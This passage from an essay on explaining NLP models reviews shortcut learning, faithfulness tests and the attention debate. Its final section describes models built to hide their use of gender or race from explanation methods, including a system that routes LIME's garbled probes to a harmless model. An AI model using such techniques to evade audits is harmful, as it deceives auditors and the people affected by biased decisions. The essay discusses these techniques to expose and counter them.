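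Eisenstein also uses a toy grammar to show that few datasets could meet the standard. Suppose half of all reviews are positive, each review has one adjective, and a tenth of the reviews of each kind use negation, as in "isn't disappointing" or "wasn't great". Positive adjectives then appear in 90% of the positive reviews and 10% of the negative ones, so they predict the label well even if the people who collected the data introduced no bias. Exactly half the reviews of each kind would have to use negation for neither the adjective nor the negation to predict the label by itself. Even then, replacing "great" with "disappointing" would reverse a review's sentiment, so a model would be wrong to ignore the adjective.

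*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) shows that a dataset can meet the standard and still reward a shortcut. It gives a training set of four phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model could memorize the pairs and then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing pairs of words would not solve the problem, because longer combinations could mislead a model in the same way. Balancing every combination would leave nothing for a model to learn.

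*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that many features that researchers call spurious do affect the correct label. For example, "not" is a notorious shortcut in NLI, but adding it to a hypothesis often turns an entailment into a contradiction, so a model that ignored the word would be worse at the task.

These objections suggest that soundness depends less on which words a model uses than on how it uses them. A sentiment model may reasonably count "amazing" in favour of a positive label as long as a negation can outweigh it, so a high score for "amazing" in one review is not evidence of a fault. A developer would have to check whether the word still pushes the model towards "positive" in "The film was not amazing".

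Someone still has to decide what the right use is. Eisenstein concludes that nobody can meaningfully define a spurious feature without knowing the task and the language. Whoever sets the task makes part of the decision, since a company that only wants to sort film reviews may accept shortcuts that a researcher studying language understanding would not. The rest depends on expertise, and experts can be wrong. Lu and Datta state that "not" should reverse the sentiment only when it comes directly before the word or phrase it applies to, but "Good it is not" is a negative review even though "not" comes after "good". The bank regulators wanted independent people to check such judgements, but in research on language models, the people who design a test usually also decide what a sound model should do on it.

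### Hard cases

Lu and Datta discuss the string "film the good very is". It is not an English sentence, so strictly it has no sentiment, but most people and most models would call it positive. Lu and Datta consider that answer justified. Ignoring word order here breaks a linguistic rule but is not a fault, since it is sensible for a sentiment model to guess what a garbled review means. It would be a fault if the model also ignored order where it changes the meaning, as in "The film is good, not bad" and "The film is bad, not good", which contain the same words. A model choosing a verb form should generally be more sensitive to order, because that task depends on grammatical structure.

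Human readers take shortcuts too. Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that when people are asked who the president of the United States is, they name the current one, although the question could be about 2019 or about the television series *The West Wing*. They consider such default assumptions essential to understanding language because speakers leave so much unsaid. A default becomes a problem when a reader keeps to it after the context has ruled it out. People sometimes do this, and they make other mistakes as well, as the crowd workers did on HANS. A model that imitated human readers perfectly would share their mistakes, so soundness must be judged by what the task requires. Showing that a model reasons as people do would therefore not be enough to show that it is sound.

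The hardest case is a model that gets the right answers in a way that no linguist has described. Such a model seems less sound when judged by Lu and Datta's phrase "the correct linguistic concepts" or by the regulators' 2011 preference for designs that fit published research. But a linguistic rule usually specifies what the answer must depend on, not how to compute it. English grammar, for example, requires a verb to agree with its subject but does not prescribe a procedure for finding the subject. A model may find the subject in an unfamiliar way and still be sound, provided that it changes the verb form when the subject's number changes and keeps the same form when only irrelevant words change.

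A developer should be more suspicious if the route depends on something that only correlates with the subject, such as a position near the start of the sentence. Moving the subject would then expose the fault. If the model passes every such test that anyone can devise, linguistic theory would be the only remaining reason to call it unsound, and the theory might be incomplete. The developer would still have some reason for caution, because nobody could predict which sentences the model might get wrong without understanding the route.

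## The argument for using explanations to find faults

A developer who knows which features a sound model should use can compare them with the features that an explanation shows and see where the model deviates. Explanations can confirm that a model follows linguistic rules, but Lu and Datta hold that they are "equally, if not more, insightful when deviating" from those rules. They want to use explanations to diagnose conceptual soundness, and not only to check that a model's reasoning looks plausible. They also see a use for explanations in building challenge sets. Researchers rarely consult explanations for this, although an explanation can suggest which changes to a sentence would make a model fail.

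*Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) gives a medical example in which the explanation for a predicted diagnosis is the name of a hospital. No doctor would accept that as a reason. But the explanation accurately reflects what the model learned from its training data, and it shows people that the prediction may be unreliable.

### Four premises

Lu and Datta state their view in a few sentences and don't set out the argument step by step. It seems to need four premises:

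1. A model can be accurate and still reason unsoundly.
2. The explanation is faithful enough to show what the model relied on.
3. The linguistic rule is one that the task requires.
4. Someone notices that the explanation deviates from the rule.

If all four hold, the deviation is evidence of a fault in the model.

There is good evidence that accuracy can hide unsound reasoning. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development set. On pairs from the HANS challenge set that swap subject and object, such as the one about the doctors and the lawyers, they scored between 0% and 66%. Nobody could have picked out the better models from their MNLI scores. Explanations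 are most useful when nobody suspects a shortcut, because somebody who already suspects one can test for it with a challenge set like HANS and needs no explanation.

Of the four premises, the one about faithfulness is the most open to doubt, because every popular explanation method fails on some inputs. Lu and Datta first tested their method on small artificial tasks whose correct explanations they knew. Its success there is encouraging, but the method may be less accurate for BERT.

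It is easiest to dispute whether a task requires a rule when the rule isn't about grammar. Lu and Datta's own rule about negation, for example, fails on "Good it is not", and a model that departed from the rule on that sentence would be right.

Finally, a deviation is useful only if someone notices it. The deviation may be a word missing from the highlights, which readers will notice only if they ask beforehand which words should be there. This is hardest for faults that nobody suspects.

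### The problem of blame

Suppose an explanation indicates that a model chose a verb form because of the wrong noun. The model may really have done so, or the explanation may be wrong. A common way to check an explanation is to alter the highest-scoring parts of the input and see how far the model's output falls. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that the output may fall only because the altered input is unnatural, which is also a problem for removal-based attribution. They report that they could not think of an experimental test that would distinguish between a fault in the model, a fault in the explanation method and the side effects of altering the input.

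They therefore turned to axioms, conditions that an attribution method should satisfy for any model. One axiom, sensitivity, requires that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the model's outputs for them differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. Plain gradients violate this. For example, a model's output might rise from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stay at 1. If x is 0 in the baseline and 2 in the input, the outputs differ, but the slope at 2 is zero, so the gradient gives x a score of zero. Another axiom, implementation invariance, requires a method to give the same scores for any two networks that return the same outputs for all inputs, even if they compute those outputs differently.

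Axioms can show that an explanation method is defective without any assumption about whether a particular model is sound. But they can't settle whether the model or the method is at fault for a given deviation, because methods that satisfy them can still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. When the inputs change from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3, the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients attributes the whole increase to the first input, while Shapley values attribute half to each. They concede that preferring one answer seems "somewhat subjective". If the inputs were words and only the first should matter, Shapley values would show a deviation and integrated gradients would not.

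In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) studied which words were to blame for a model's answer, using a procedure called input reduction. They scored each word by how much the model's confidence in its answer would fall without it, as the simplest removal-based method does. To save time, they estimated these scores from gradients, which in their experiments chose the same words for removal. They deleted the word with the lowest score, scored the remaining words again, and continued for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. To find shorter versions, they also tried deleting other low-scoring words at each step. One would expect the remaining words to be the ones that mattered.

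Feng and colleagues shortened models' inputs, often until they were meaningless. One model had to read a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and answer "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" With the question cut to the single word "did", the model still gave the correct answer, "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The shortened questions from SQuAD, the dataset that contains this example, averaged 2.3 words, and the shortened hypotheses from SNLI averaged 1.5.

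People could not do the same. Crowd workers scored 81 out of 100 on the original SQuAD questions but 32 on the reduced versions. Their accuracy fell from 76% to 28% on SNLI pairs whose answer was entailment. Feng and colleagues also showed the workers reduced texts beside versions of the same length with words deleted at random, and the workers preferred each about half the time.

Another SQuAD question shows why a strange explanation may not be the method's fault. In the passage, one football team, the Panthers, used the San Jose State practice facility, and another, the Broncos, practised at Stanford University. The question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The word "Broncos" had the lowest score. Someone seeing this on a heat map would probably conclude that the method was broken, because nobody can answer the question without knowing which team it is about. But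 when Feng and colleagues deleted the word, the model gave the same correct answer with almost the same confidence, so the low score was accurate. They describe this as "not a failure of the interpretation method but of the model itself".

Their verdict is plausible, but the deletion leaves an ungrammatical question, and Feng and colleagues themselves point out that neural models are overconfident about inputs unlike their training data. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" would be a cleaner test, because the question would still be natural and a sound model should change its answer to the San Jose State facility.

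Feng and colleagues gathered further evidence by changing the model and keeping the procedure. They fine-tuned the models to be as uncertain as possible about the reduced texts while still answering ordinary ones correctly. Accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed, but the reduced SQuAD questions grew to an average of 5.0 words, and the one about Tesla shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?" Crowd workers' scores on the reduced SQuAD questions rose from 32 to 52. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened texts did not have this effect. Since the same procedure gave more sensible results with a different model, the original model must have been partly responsible for the nonsense. This doesn't establish that the new model processes full questions any better, because it may only have learned to give less confident predictions on fragments.

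The explanation method is also partly at fault. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important in one step, when Feng and colleagues deleted only the lowest-scoring word. A heat map suggests that a model adds up separate contributions from the words. When those contributions depend this heavily on which other words are present, the map can mislead even if every score is correct.

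### How much a deviation is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much the method matters. Suppose that 30% of a group of models have a certain fault. Method A flags a deviation in 80% of the faulty models and mistakenly in 10% of the sound ones. Method B is tuned to look plausible, so it tends to highlight the right words whatever the model does. It flags only 20% of the faulty models, and also 10% of the sound ones. The table shows both methods applied to 2,000 models, 600 faulty and 1,400 sound.

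| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty models flagged | 480 | 120 |
| Sound models flagged | 140 | 140 |
| Probability of a fault after a flag | 77% | 46% |
| Probability of a fault after a clean result | 9% | 28% |

With method A, 480 of the 620 flagged models are faulty, which gives the 77%. A clean result lowers the probability of a fault from 30% to 9%. With method B, a clean result lowers it only to 28%, because the method also returns a clean result for 80% of the faulty models. Method B's explanations would look excellent, but a developer would learn almost nothing from them. An explanation is reassuring only to the extent that the method would have revealed a fault if there were one.

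Lu and Datta's "if not more" holds for some methods but not others. Suppose a hypothetical method C flags 99% of faulty models but also half of the sound ones. A flag from method C raises the probability of a fault to 46%, the same as with method B, while a clean result lowers it to less than 1%. For method C, agreement with the rule is therefore much more informative than deviation. Deviation is more informative when a method misses many faults but rarely raises a false alarm, and tuning a method to look plausible is likely to produce this pattern of errors.

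A developer with only method B can still check a flag by treating it as a prediction. If the model has the fault that the explanation suggests, it should fail on certain new inputs, which the developer can write and run through the model. Lu and Datta did this for NLI, sentiment analysis and subject-verb agreement. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 70% of faulty models and 5% of sound ones fail the new test. Method B flagged 120 faulty models and 140 sound ones, so 84 faulty models and 7 sound ones would fail. A flagged model that fails therefore has a 92% probability of being faulty, up from 46%, while one that passes has a 21% probability.

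The calculation assumes that a flagged sound model is no more likely to fail the test than any other sound model, and likewise for faulty models. This could easily be wrong. If a method flags a sound model because the method ran it on garbled sentences, and the new inputs are garbled in the same way, the model may fail them for the same reason. The developer would then be counting one piece of evidence twice. The new inputs should therefore be ordinary sentences with clear right answers wherever possible.

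### Judging the explanation by the rule

Other researchers have treated deviations as faults in the explanation method instead of the model. They assume that the model follows the linguistic rule and give a method a lower score when its explanations don't reflect that rule.

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, took English sentences from Wikipedia and cut each off just before a verb. They trained four small neural networks to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. When a network was right, they expected a good explanation method to give its highest score to the verb's subject, and they tested this on about 1.4 million sentences. When a network was wrong, they expected only that the highest-scoring word would be a noun with the grammatical number the network had predicted.

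LRP and DeepLIFT, which trace the output back through the network layer by layer, picked the subject in 85–91% of the correctly predicted cases. The simplest gradient method did so in 19–63%, depending on the network. The better versions of LIMSSE, a relative of LIME that Poerner and colleagues had designed themselves, scored 62–67%, about the same as always picking the last word before the verb. They had an independent reason to attribute this result to LIMSSE, because it samples runs of at most six words and so cannot detect that a verb depends on a subject further away.

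Poerner and colleagues argue that a good explanation method should reflect what the model attends to, even when humans attend to something else. In their example, the surname "Kolstad" appears 13 times in a collection of newsgroup posts, 11 of them in posts about electronics. A model that sorts these posts by topic has probably learned the name as a sign of electronics, although a human annotator did not mark it as relevant.

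The same could happen with agreement. In "few if any events in history are", the subject is "events", but "few" is also a good clue that the verb is plural. A faithful explanation of a network that used "few" would lose a point. Poerner and colleagues accept that the absolute scores should be taken with "a grain of salt" but maintain that comparisons between methods are still valid, which is true only if such cases affect all methods about equally. A program that found the subject by parsing the sentence, without consulting the network, would get a perfect score. Jacovi and Goldberg list Poerner and colleagues' paper among those that conflate plausibility with faithfulness.

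Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, separated the two. They used larger language models, which predict the next word of a text. Because the choice of a word like "vote" depends on more than grammar, they replaced each model's final layer with one that predicted only whether the next verb was singular or plural, or whether the next pronoun was masculine or feminine. For verbs, they divided the preceding nouns into cues, which have the same number as the correct verb, and attractors, which have the other number. An explanation passed if it scored at least one cue above every attractor when the model was right, or at least one attractor above every cue when the model was wrong.

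Ding and Koehn call this a test of plausibility. They tested faithfulness separately, by checking whether the scores stayed similar after changes that should not affect the model's reasoning. For example, they changed "The nun bought the son a gift because" to "The woman bought the boy a gift because". They also compared each model with a smaller one trained to imitate it.

The two kinds of test sometimes favoured different methods. For one type of network on artificial sentences about grammatical number, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, passed the plausibility test 95% of the time, against 89% for integrated gradients. But when Ding and Koehn swapped words in sentences that the network got right, the correlation between the old and new scores was only 0.48 for SmoothGrad and 0.74 for integrated gradients. They conclude that explanations are trustworthy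 only when they do well on both kinds of test, so an implausible explanation still counts against the method.

One of Ding and Koehn's examples shows the risk in this. A model was given "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery" and correctly predicted a singular verb. The subject is "fact", but all three explanation methods gave their highest score to "recovery". All three would have failed by Poerner and colleagues' standard. Ding and Koehn suggest that the model may have used a cue other than the subject. The explanations pass under their rules because "recovery" is also singular.

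Both the model and the methods may be at fault, but this deviation alone cannot show that. Blaming the model means assuming that the explanations are faithful and the model relied on "recovery", while blaming the methods means assuming that it relied on "fact", and these assumptions contradict each other. The three methods agree, which is some reason to blame the model, but a weak one, because all three use gradients and could share an error. A developer could change the ending to "there were some recoveries". If the model then predicted a plural verb, it would almost certainly be at fault.

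We can infer that an explanation is bad because it deviates from the rule if there is separate evidence that the model follows the rule. For example, tests might show that the model's verb form always changes with the number of the subject and never with the number of another noun.

A correct answer is much weaker evidence. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, reports advice from Fan and colleagues to compare explanations with human annotations only when the model's prediction is correct and confident. This excludes some doubtful cases, but the model in the Broncos example was still correct and confident after the team's name was removed. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) notes that language models struggle with agreement in complex sentences that people also find difficult. This may mean that the models use specific patterns or surface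 cues instead of a general rule. If so, assuming that they follow the rule is riskiest on the hard sentences.

Scores for agreement with human expectations also depend partly on the model being explained. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024) found that fine-tuning language models to classify text more accurately made the same attribution methods agree considerably better with human annotations. SmoothGrad passed Ding and Koehn's test on 84% of real sentences with one type of network and 58% with another. *ExSum* (2022) makes a more modest case for such scores, suggesting that when two explanations are equally correct, the one closer to human expectations may be preferable because it is easier to understand.

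Researchers still use grammar in this way. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared explanation methods on BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-3, and treated the verb's subject as the correct explanation. It improved on many earlier tests by using natural sentences instead of short templates, but natural sentences often contain clues to the verb's number besides the subject.

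A bad comparison of this kind can also spoil a later search for faults. If the models in it don't follow the rule, methods that highlight the subject anyway, as method B would, will score better. A developer who then used the winning method to look for faults would be using one that tends to hide them. Researchers can avoid this by comparing methods on models whose reasoning they already know, including some they have deliberately made faulty.

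## How faithfulness is tested

Before blaming a model for a deviation, a developer needs some evidence that the explanation is faithful. Nobody can check an explanation directly against the model's reasoning, because the reasoning is what the explanation is meant to reveal. Researchers instead test for properties that they expect a faithful explanation to have. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the tests in use by 2020, which they did not necessarily endorse:

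- The model assumption: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process.
- The prediction assumption: on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- The linearity assumption: some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest.

All three have counterexamples, so a faithful method can fail these tests and an unfaithful one can pass them.

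### Models that give the same answers

Under the model assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. Two sorting algorithms are a counterexample, since they can return the same list in different ways. The counterexample hardly matters to a developer who only wants to know which words affect the answer, because if two models agree on every possible input, changing a word has the same effect on both.

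But nobody can check every possible input. Suppose that every positive review in a collection contains both "great" and "five stars", and no negative review contains either. One model classifies reviews by whether they contain "great", and another by whether they contain "five stars". The two models classify every review in the collection the same way, but a faithful method must explain them differently. McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models were a real case, with nearly identical scores on MNLI and very different ones on HANS.

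The same assumption supports a test for explanations that can make predictions, such as a short list of rules. If the rules and the model make different predictions for the same input, the rules cannot be a complete account of the model. Matching predictions are weaker evidence that the rules are faithful. For example, the rule "positive if the review contains 'five stars'" and the model that relies on "great" would make the same prediction for every review in the collection, even though they depend on different words.

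Other explanations cannot make predictions, but a person or a second model can use them to guess what the original model will answer. Simulatability measures how much the explanations improve these guesses, and Lyu and colleagues consider it a sensible test of faithfulness if researchers control for label leakage. An explanation leaks the label when it gives away the answer without describing the reasoning, in the extreme case by simply stating the answer. A second model can also learn to use cues that people would overlook, such as a punctuation mark that appears only in explanations of one label. As one remedy, Pruthi and colleagues proposed in 2022 to give the second model explanations during training but not during the test.

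### Similar inputs

The prediction assumption leads to tests of stability, in which researchers change an input slightly and check whether the explanation stays much the same. Early versions did not account for whether the change had also affected the model's behavior. Later versions compare explanations only where the model's outputs are also similar. Ding and Koehn's word swaps, such as "woman" for "nun", were a test of this type.

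Lyu and colleagues give a counterexample with two pictures of cats that differ only in the length of the fur. A model might recognize one cat by its body and the other by its ears, and be equally confident about both. A faithful explanation would have to differ between the two pictures, and would score worse on a stability test as a result. Lyu and colleagues also cite experiments by Ju and colleagues in which models gave similar texts the same label for different reasons.

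Testing explanation methods for stability has a serious drawback when the aim is to find faults. Suppose a model relies on "disappointed" in one review and on "Iran" in a near copy of it. The developer would want to find this inconsistency, but the method that revealed it would get a lower score. Lyu and colleagues do not recommend stability as a measure of faithfulness, although they note that people find stable explanations easier to understand.

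### The dispute over attention

The model and prediction assumptions both played a part in the dispute over attention weights. Most of the experiments used an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word, in this case in both directions. It produces a list of numbers hₜ for each position t. An attention module then gives each position a weight αₜ, with the weights adding up to 1, and the model bases its prediction on the weighted average. For a model that chooses between two labels, the output is

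ŷ = σ(θ · Σₜ αₜhₜ),

where θ is a list of learned numbers and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, gradients and the effect of leaving the word out. They used a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between attention and gradients averaged about 0.4 for sentences from film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts about baseball or hockey.

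They then replaced the LSTM with a simpler network that processes each word separately. The correlations rose to 0.69 for the film reviews and about 0.65 for the newsgroup posts. This suggests that the LSTM's figures were low because its numbers at the position of "waste" also carry information from the surrounding words. A high weight at that position is therefore not necessarily a high weight on the word "waste".

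Next, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the model fixed. They shuffled the weights for each input 100 times. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For one negative film review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the output was 0.01, where 0 means negative. The search found weights that emphasized "was" instead, and the output was still 0.01. Shuffling this review's weights changed the output by a median of 0.006.

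For example, suppose the LSTM has spread the evidence of a negative opinion so widely that θ · hₜ is –4.6 at both "waste" and "was". However the weight is divided between these two positions, the prediction is σ(–4.6), or about 0.01. A heat map that shows only one of the words will seem to identify the cause of the prediction, but moving all the weight to the other word's position would give the same result.

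There were exceptions. When a model predicted from hospital notes that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the attention weights often changed the output a great deal. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in the notes indicated diabetes very reliably, so the prediction depended on attention to them.

Jacovi and Goldberg classify this argument under the prediction assumption, because it compares different explanations of nearly the same decision. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that the alternative weights did not come from the model. Jain and Wallace had inserted them separately for each input, although the attention module and the rest of the network had been trained together. This gave the search a lot of freedom. An IMDb review has 179 words on average, so the search could adjust 179 weights and had to preserve only one output. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the attention module might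 have been unlikely to produce the alternative weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four experiments. In the first, they forced the model to give every position the same weight. On the newsgroup posts, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell only from 0.942 to 0.934, so the model hardly needed attention for this task. They concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped both news datasets. Jain and Wallace had found their lowest correlations on the newsgroup posts, so those correlations are weak evidence about attention in models that depend on it.

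They then trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies without deliberate manipulation. It was quite stable for sentences from film reviews but varied widely for patients without diabetes. That variation makes the very different weights Jain and Wallace found for those patients less surprising.

The next experiment tested whether attention weights were useful to another model. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple network that reads each word in isolation and forced it to use the LSTM's attention weights. On IMDb it scored 0.905, compared with 0.888 when it learned its own weights and 0.863 with equal weights. The LSTM had evidently given more attention to informative words. But the LSTM may not have relied on the words that helped the simple network, so this is only indirect evidence of faithfulness.

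Finally, "Attention is not not Explanation" trained a second LSTM to imitate the first one's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. This answers the paper's own objection, because the alternative weights come from a working model. On the measure used, the difference between two sets of weights can range from 0 to about 0.69. On IMDb, one imitator reached a difference of 0.615 and an F1 score of 0.905, about the same as the original. On the diabetes task, an imitator with a difference of 0.646 scored only 0.690, compared with 0.775 for the original. The simple network scored only 0.700 on IMDb when it used attention weights from such imitators, but on a task about types of anaemia these weights worked as well as the originals.

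Concluding that attention is unfaithful wherever a successful imitator exists relies on the model assumption. The imitator's weights determine how the imitator combines its numbers, so both heat maps could be accurate, each for its own model. The imitators show that a model's predictions do not determine its attention, but leave open whether the words with high weights caused the original model's predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that earlier work had left this question largely unanswered.

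Wiegreffe and Pinter found Jain and Wallace's low correlations convincing and confirmed that in some tasks the same predictions can come with very different attention weights. But Jain and Wallace thought that a model should highlight all the plausible explanations of its output, while Wiegreffe and Pinter thought it was enough for attention to provide one of them.

Later researchers tried to make attention more faithful, and *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several of their modifications, including sparser weights and adjustments for the size of the numbers that the weights multiply. It also cites Bastings and Filippova, who questioned why anyone should worry about the faithfulness of attention when other methods already measure the importance of words. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) observes that both sides of the debate over attention had relied mainly on experiments.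 Those experiments used networks with a single layer of attention, so their figures do not carry over to BERT and current language models, which have many. A strange attention map may be worth investigating, but one that looks right is poor evidence that the model is sound.

### Deleting the highlighted words

If a heat map correctly shows which words matter, deleting those words should change the output, and deleting the others should not. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into two widely used measures. It includes seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each answer. It measures agreement with this evidence separately from faithfulness, and calls the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

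Let m(x) be the model's probability for the label that it predicts from the full text x, and let r be the highlighted words. The two measures are

comprehensiveness = m(x) – m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) – m(r alone).

High comprehensiveness means that the model becomes much less confident without the highlighted words. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) explains that sufficiency, unlike comprehensiveness, should be low for a faithful highlight, because the model should be nearly as confident with only those words.

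In this example, a model classifies the review "This movie is great. I love it." as positive with a probability of 0.95. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Highlight | Probability without these words | Probability with only these words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great, love | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| great | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| movie, it | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.43 |

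The highlight "great, love" does well on both measures. "Great" alone is nearly sufficient but not comprehensive, because the model can still use "love". A developer needs both measures. In the film review about Iran, "disappointed" could pass a sufficiency test, but a comprehensiveness test would probably expose the bias, because the model would still predict "negative" from "Iran" after "disappointed" was removed.

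The same review is a counterexample to the linearity assumption. Deleting only "great" lowers the probability by 0.02. Suppose that deleting only "love" lowers it by 0.03, to 0.92. If the words contributed independently, deleting both would lower the probability by 0.05. It actually falls by 0.40, because either word alone is enough to keep the probability high. A method that hides one word at a time would give both words scores close to zero, although the model relies on them heavily. Such a method can also miss shortcuts when a text contains two of them.

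Comprehensiveness handles this example because it removes the highlighted words together. But a highlight of the entire text gets a perfect sufficiency score of zero and usually a high comprehensiveness score too, so comparisons are fair only between highlights of similar length. Lyu and colleagues also point out that tests that delete words are circular, because they treat removal-based attribution as the correct answer and so favour methods that work by removal. An algorithm can even search directly for the highlight with the best scores. Lyu and colleagues do not think this makes the measures bad, because highlights found this way also did reasonably well on several other tests.

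### Texts unlike the training data

Like removal-based attribution, comprehensiveness and sufficiency rely on texts with missing words, which are unlike the training data. Without "great" and "love", the review reads "This movie is. I it." The model's confidence may fall because the evidence is gone or merely because the text is garbled. If the second effect is large, a method can score well by highlighting the words whose removal most damages the grammar.

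The error can also go the other way. When Feng and colleagues cut the question about Tesla to "did", the model's confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. As a highlight, "did" would therefore have a sufficiency score of –0.13 (0.78 – 0.91), better than the whole question's score of zero. But the model had probably never been trained on one-word questions, so its confidence is weak evidence of how it processed the full question.

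Researchers have proposed several fixes, but Lyu and colleagues conclude that none is perfect for text. Hooker and colleagues, working on images, take the features that a method ranks highest, delete them from both the training and test data, and retrain the model. The retrained model has learned from incomplete inputs, so they are no longer new to it. Their image classifiers still had decent accuracy with 90% of the input features removed, which suggests that accuracy fell further in earlier tests partly because the inputs were unfamiliar.

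A drawback of retraining is that it evaluates a different model from the one being explained. Suppose the original model relied on "great" and ignored "love". If every "great" is removed from the data, the new model can learn to use "love" instead and do about as well. The small drop in accuracy would then count against an explanation that had correctly identified "great". Retraining is therefore a better test of which features in the *data* are useful for prediction than of which ones a particular model uses.

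Yin and colleagues make small changes to the numbers that represent each word instead of deleting it, and choose the changes that affect the output most. The output should change more when the word is important. Lyu and colleagues object that words are unevenly spread in the space of these numbers. One word may have 100 close neighbours and another only 10, so a change of the same size is more likely to leave the second far from any real word.

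A developer who is still training the model can also hide random words in some of the training texts, so that the model becomes familiar with missing words. If the model is already trained, it is usually safer to replace a word with another that keeps the sentence natural, such as "Panthers" for "Broncos", than to delete it, though somebody has to choose the replacement.

### Tests with a known answer

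Some tests avoid these problems by using a model or dataset for which researchers already know part of the right explanation. The simplest, by Adebayo and colleagues (2018), checks whether a method's explanations depend on what the model has learned. The researcher replaces the model's learned weights with random ones and runs the method again. The predictions will change, so the explanation should too. In a related test, the researcher trains the model on data with randomly assigned labels.

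Weight randomization checks whether a method's explanations change when random weights replace the model's learned ones. A method that always highlighted adjectives would fail. Its heat maps for a good sentiment model would look excellent, but it would produce the same maps for a model that had learned nothing. Lyu and colleagues consider the test a sensible check, and it requires neither human highlights nor deleting words from the input. Passing it proves little, however, because meaningless scores computed from the weights would also change when the weights did.

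A more demanding test requires a model whose reasoning is known. Researchers can apply an explanation method to a small decision tree or a logistic regression, whose important features they can read off directly. They can also build artificial tasks, such as counting digits, or assemble documents in which only one sentence is relevant to the label. Lu and Datta tested their own method this way on small artificial tasks. However, a method that succeeds on a simple model may still fail on a large one.

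Bastings and colleagues, and independently Zhou and colleagues, brought the idea closer to real use in 2022 by planting shortcuts in ordinary datasets. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, the researcher relabels a set of reviews at random, so that nothing in the original text predicts the label. The researcher then changes all the articles to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in reviews labelled negative. A model trained on these reviews can do better than chance on new ones only by using the articles. If it labels them perfectly, a good explanation method should rank the articles as the most important words.

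Random scoring gives a baseline for the result. In a review of 20 words, two of them articles, it would rank an article first a tenth of the time. A method tuned to look plausible might do even worse, because it would rank words like "wonderful" higher, though they now have no connection with the label. Of all the tests in use, this one is closest to a developer's actual problem of finding a shortcut that the model has learned.

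Even here, the right explanation is not fully known. The model could learn to answer "positive" if the review contains "the" and "negative" otherwise. A method that gave "a" a low score would then be correct, because the model would be relying on the absence of "the" in negative reviews. A researcher can check for this by deleting "a" from some negative reviews and seeing whether the model's answer changes.

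A planted shortcut also tests a method only on shortcuts of the same type. Articles are single words, which a heat map can easily mark. The word-overlap rule in NLI depends on a relation between two sentences, so a method that reliably finds articles may still be unable to show it. To test whether a method can find overlap, researchers should plant a shortcut that involves matching words. How often people notice a shortcut in the explanations has to be measured separately, because a reader can overlook the right word even when the method ranks it first.

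### Hiding a feature from the explanation

Anyone who uses these tests assumes that nobody has designed the model to deceive them. But Pruthi and colleagues designed their model to use gender while giving almost no attention to "he" and "she". Lyu and colleagues cite that work and a 2020 study by Slack and colleagues as evidence that explanations can hide a model's use of features such as race and gender, in tasks including predicting reoffending, college admission and credit.

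Methods that remove words, such as LIME, can be fooled because they run the model on garbled texts. A company could build a system that detects such texts and sends them to a harmless model, while sending real applications to a biased one. LIME would then accurately describe the harmless model, which never decides a real case. An auditor could avoid this problem by submitting two natural applications that differ only in the applicant's gender, because the system would treat both as real.

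Jessica, a contributor to a statistics blog hosted at Columbia University, reports a more general argument from a talk by Ulrike Luxburg. A company that has refused someone a loan may not want to reveal the true reason. It can hide that reason without tampering with the model, because methods such as LIME and SHAP (a popular implementation of Shapley values) can give very different explanations of the same prediction, and the company can choose the one that suits it. Luxburg concluded that laws giving people a right to an explanation do not account for this problem.

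The threat is much smaller for developers looking for faults in their own model, since they have no reason to deceive themselves. But a developer who tries several methods and keeps the most reassuring result is making the same selection, even if by accident. Choosing the method before seeing any explanations prevents this.

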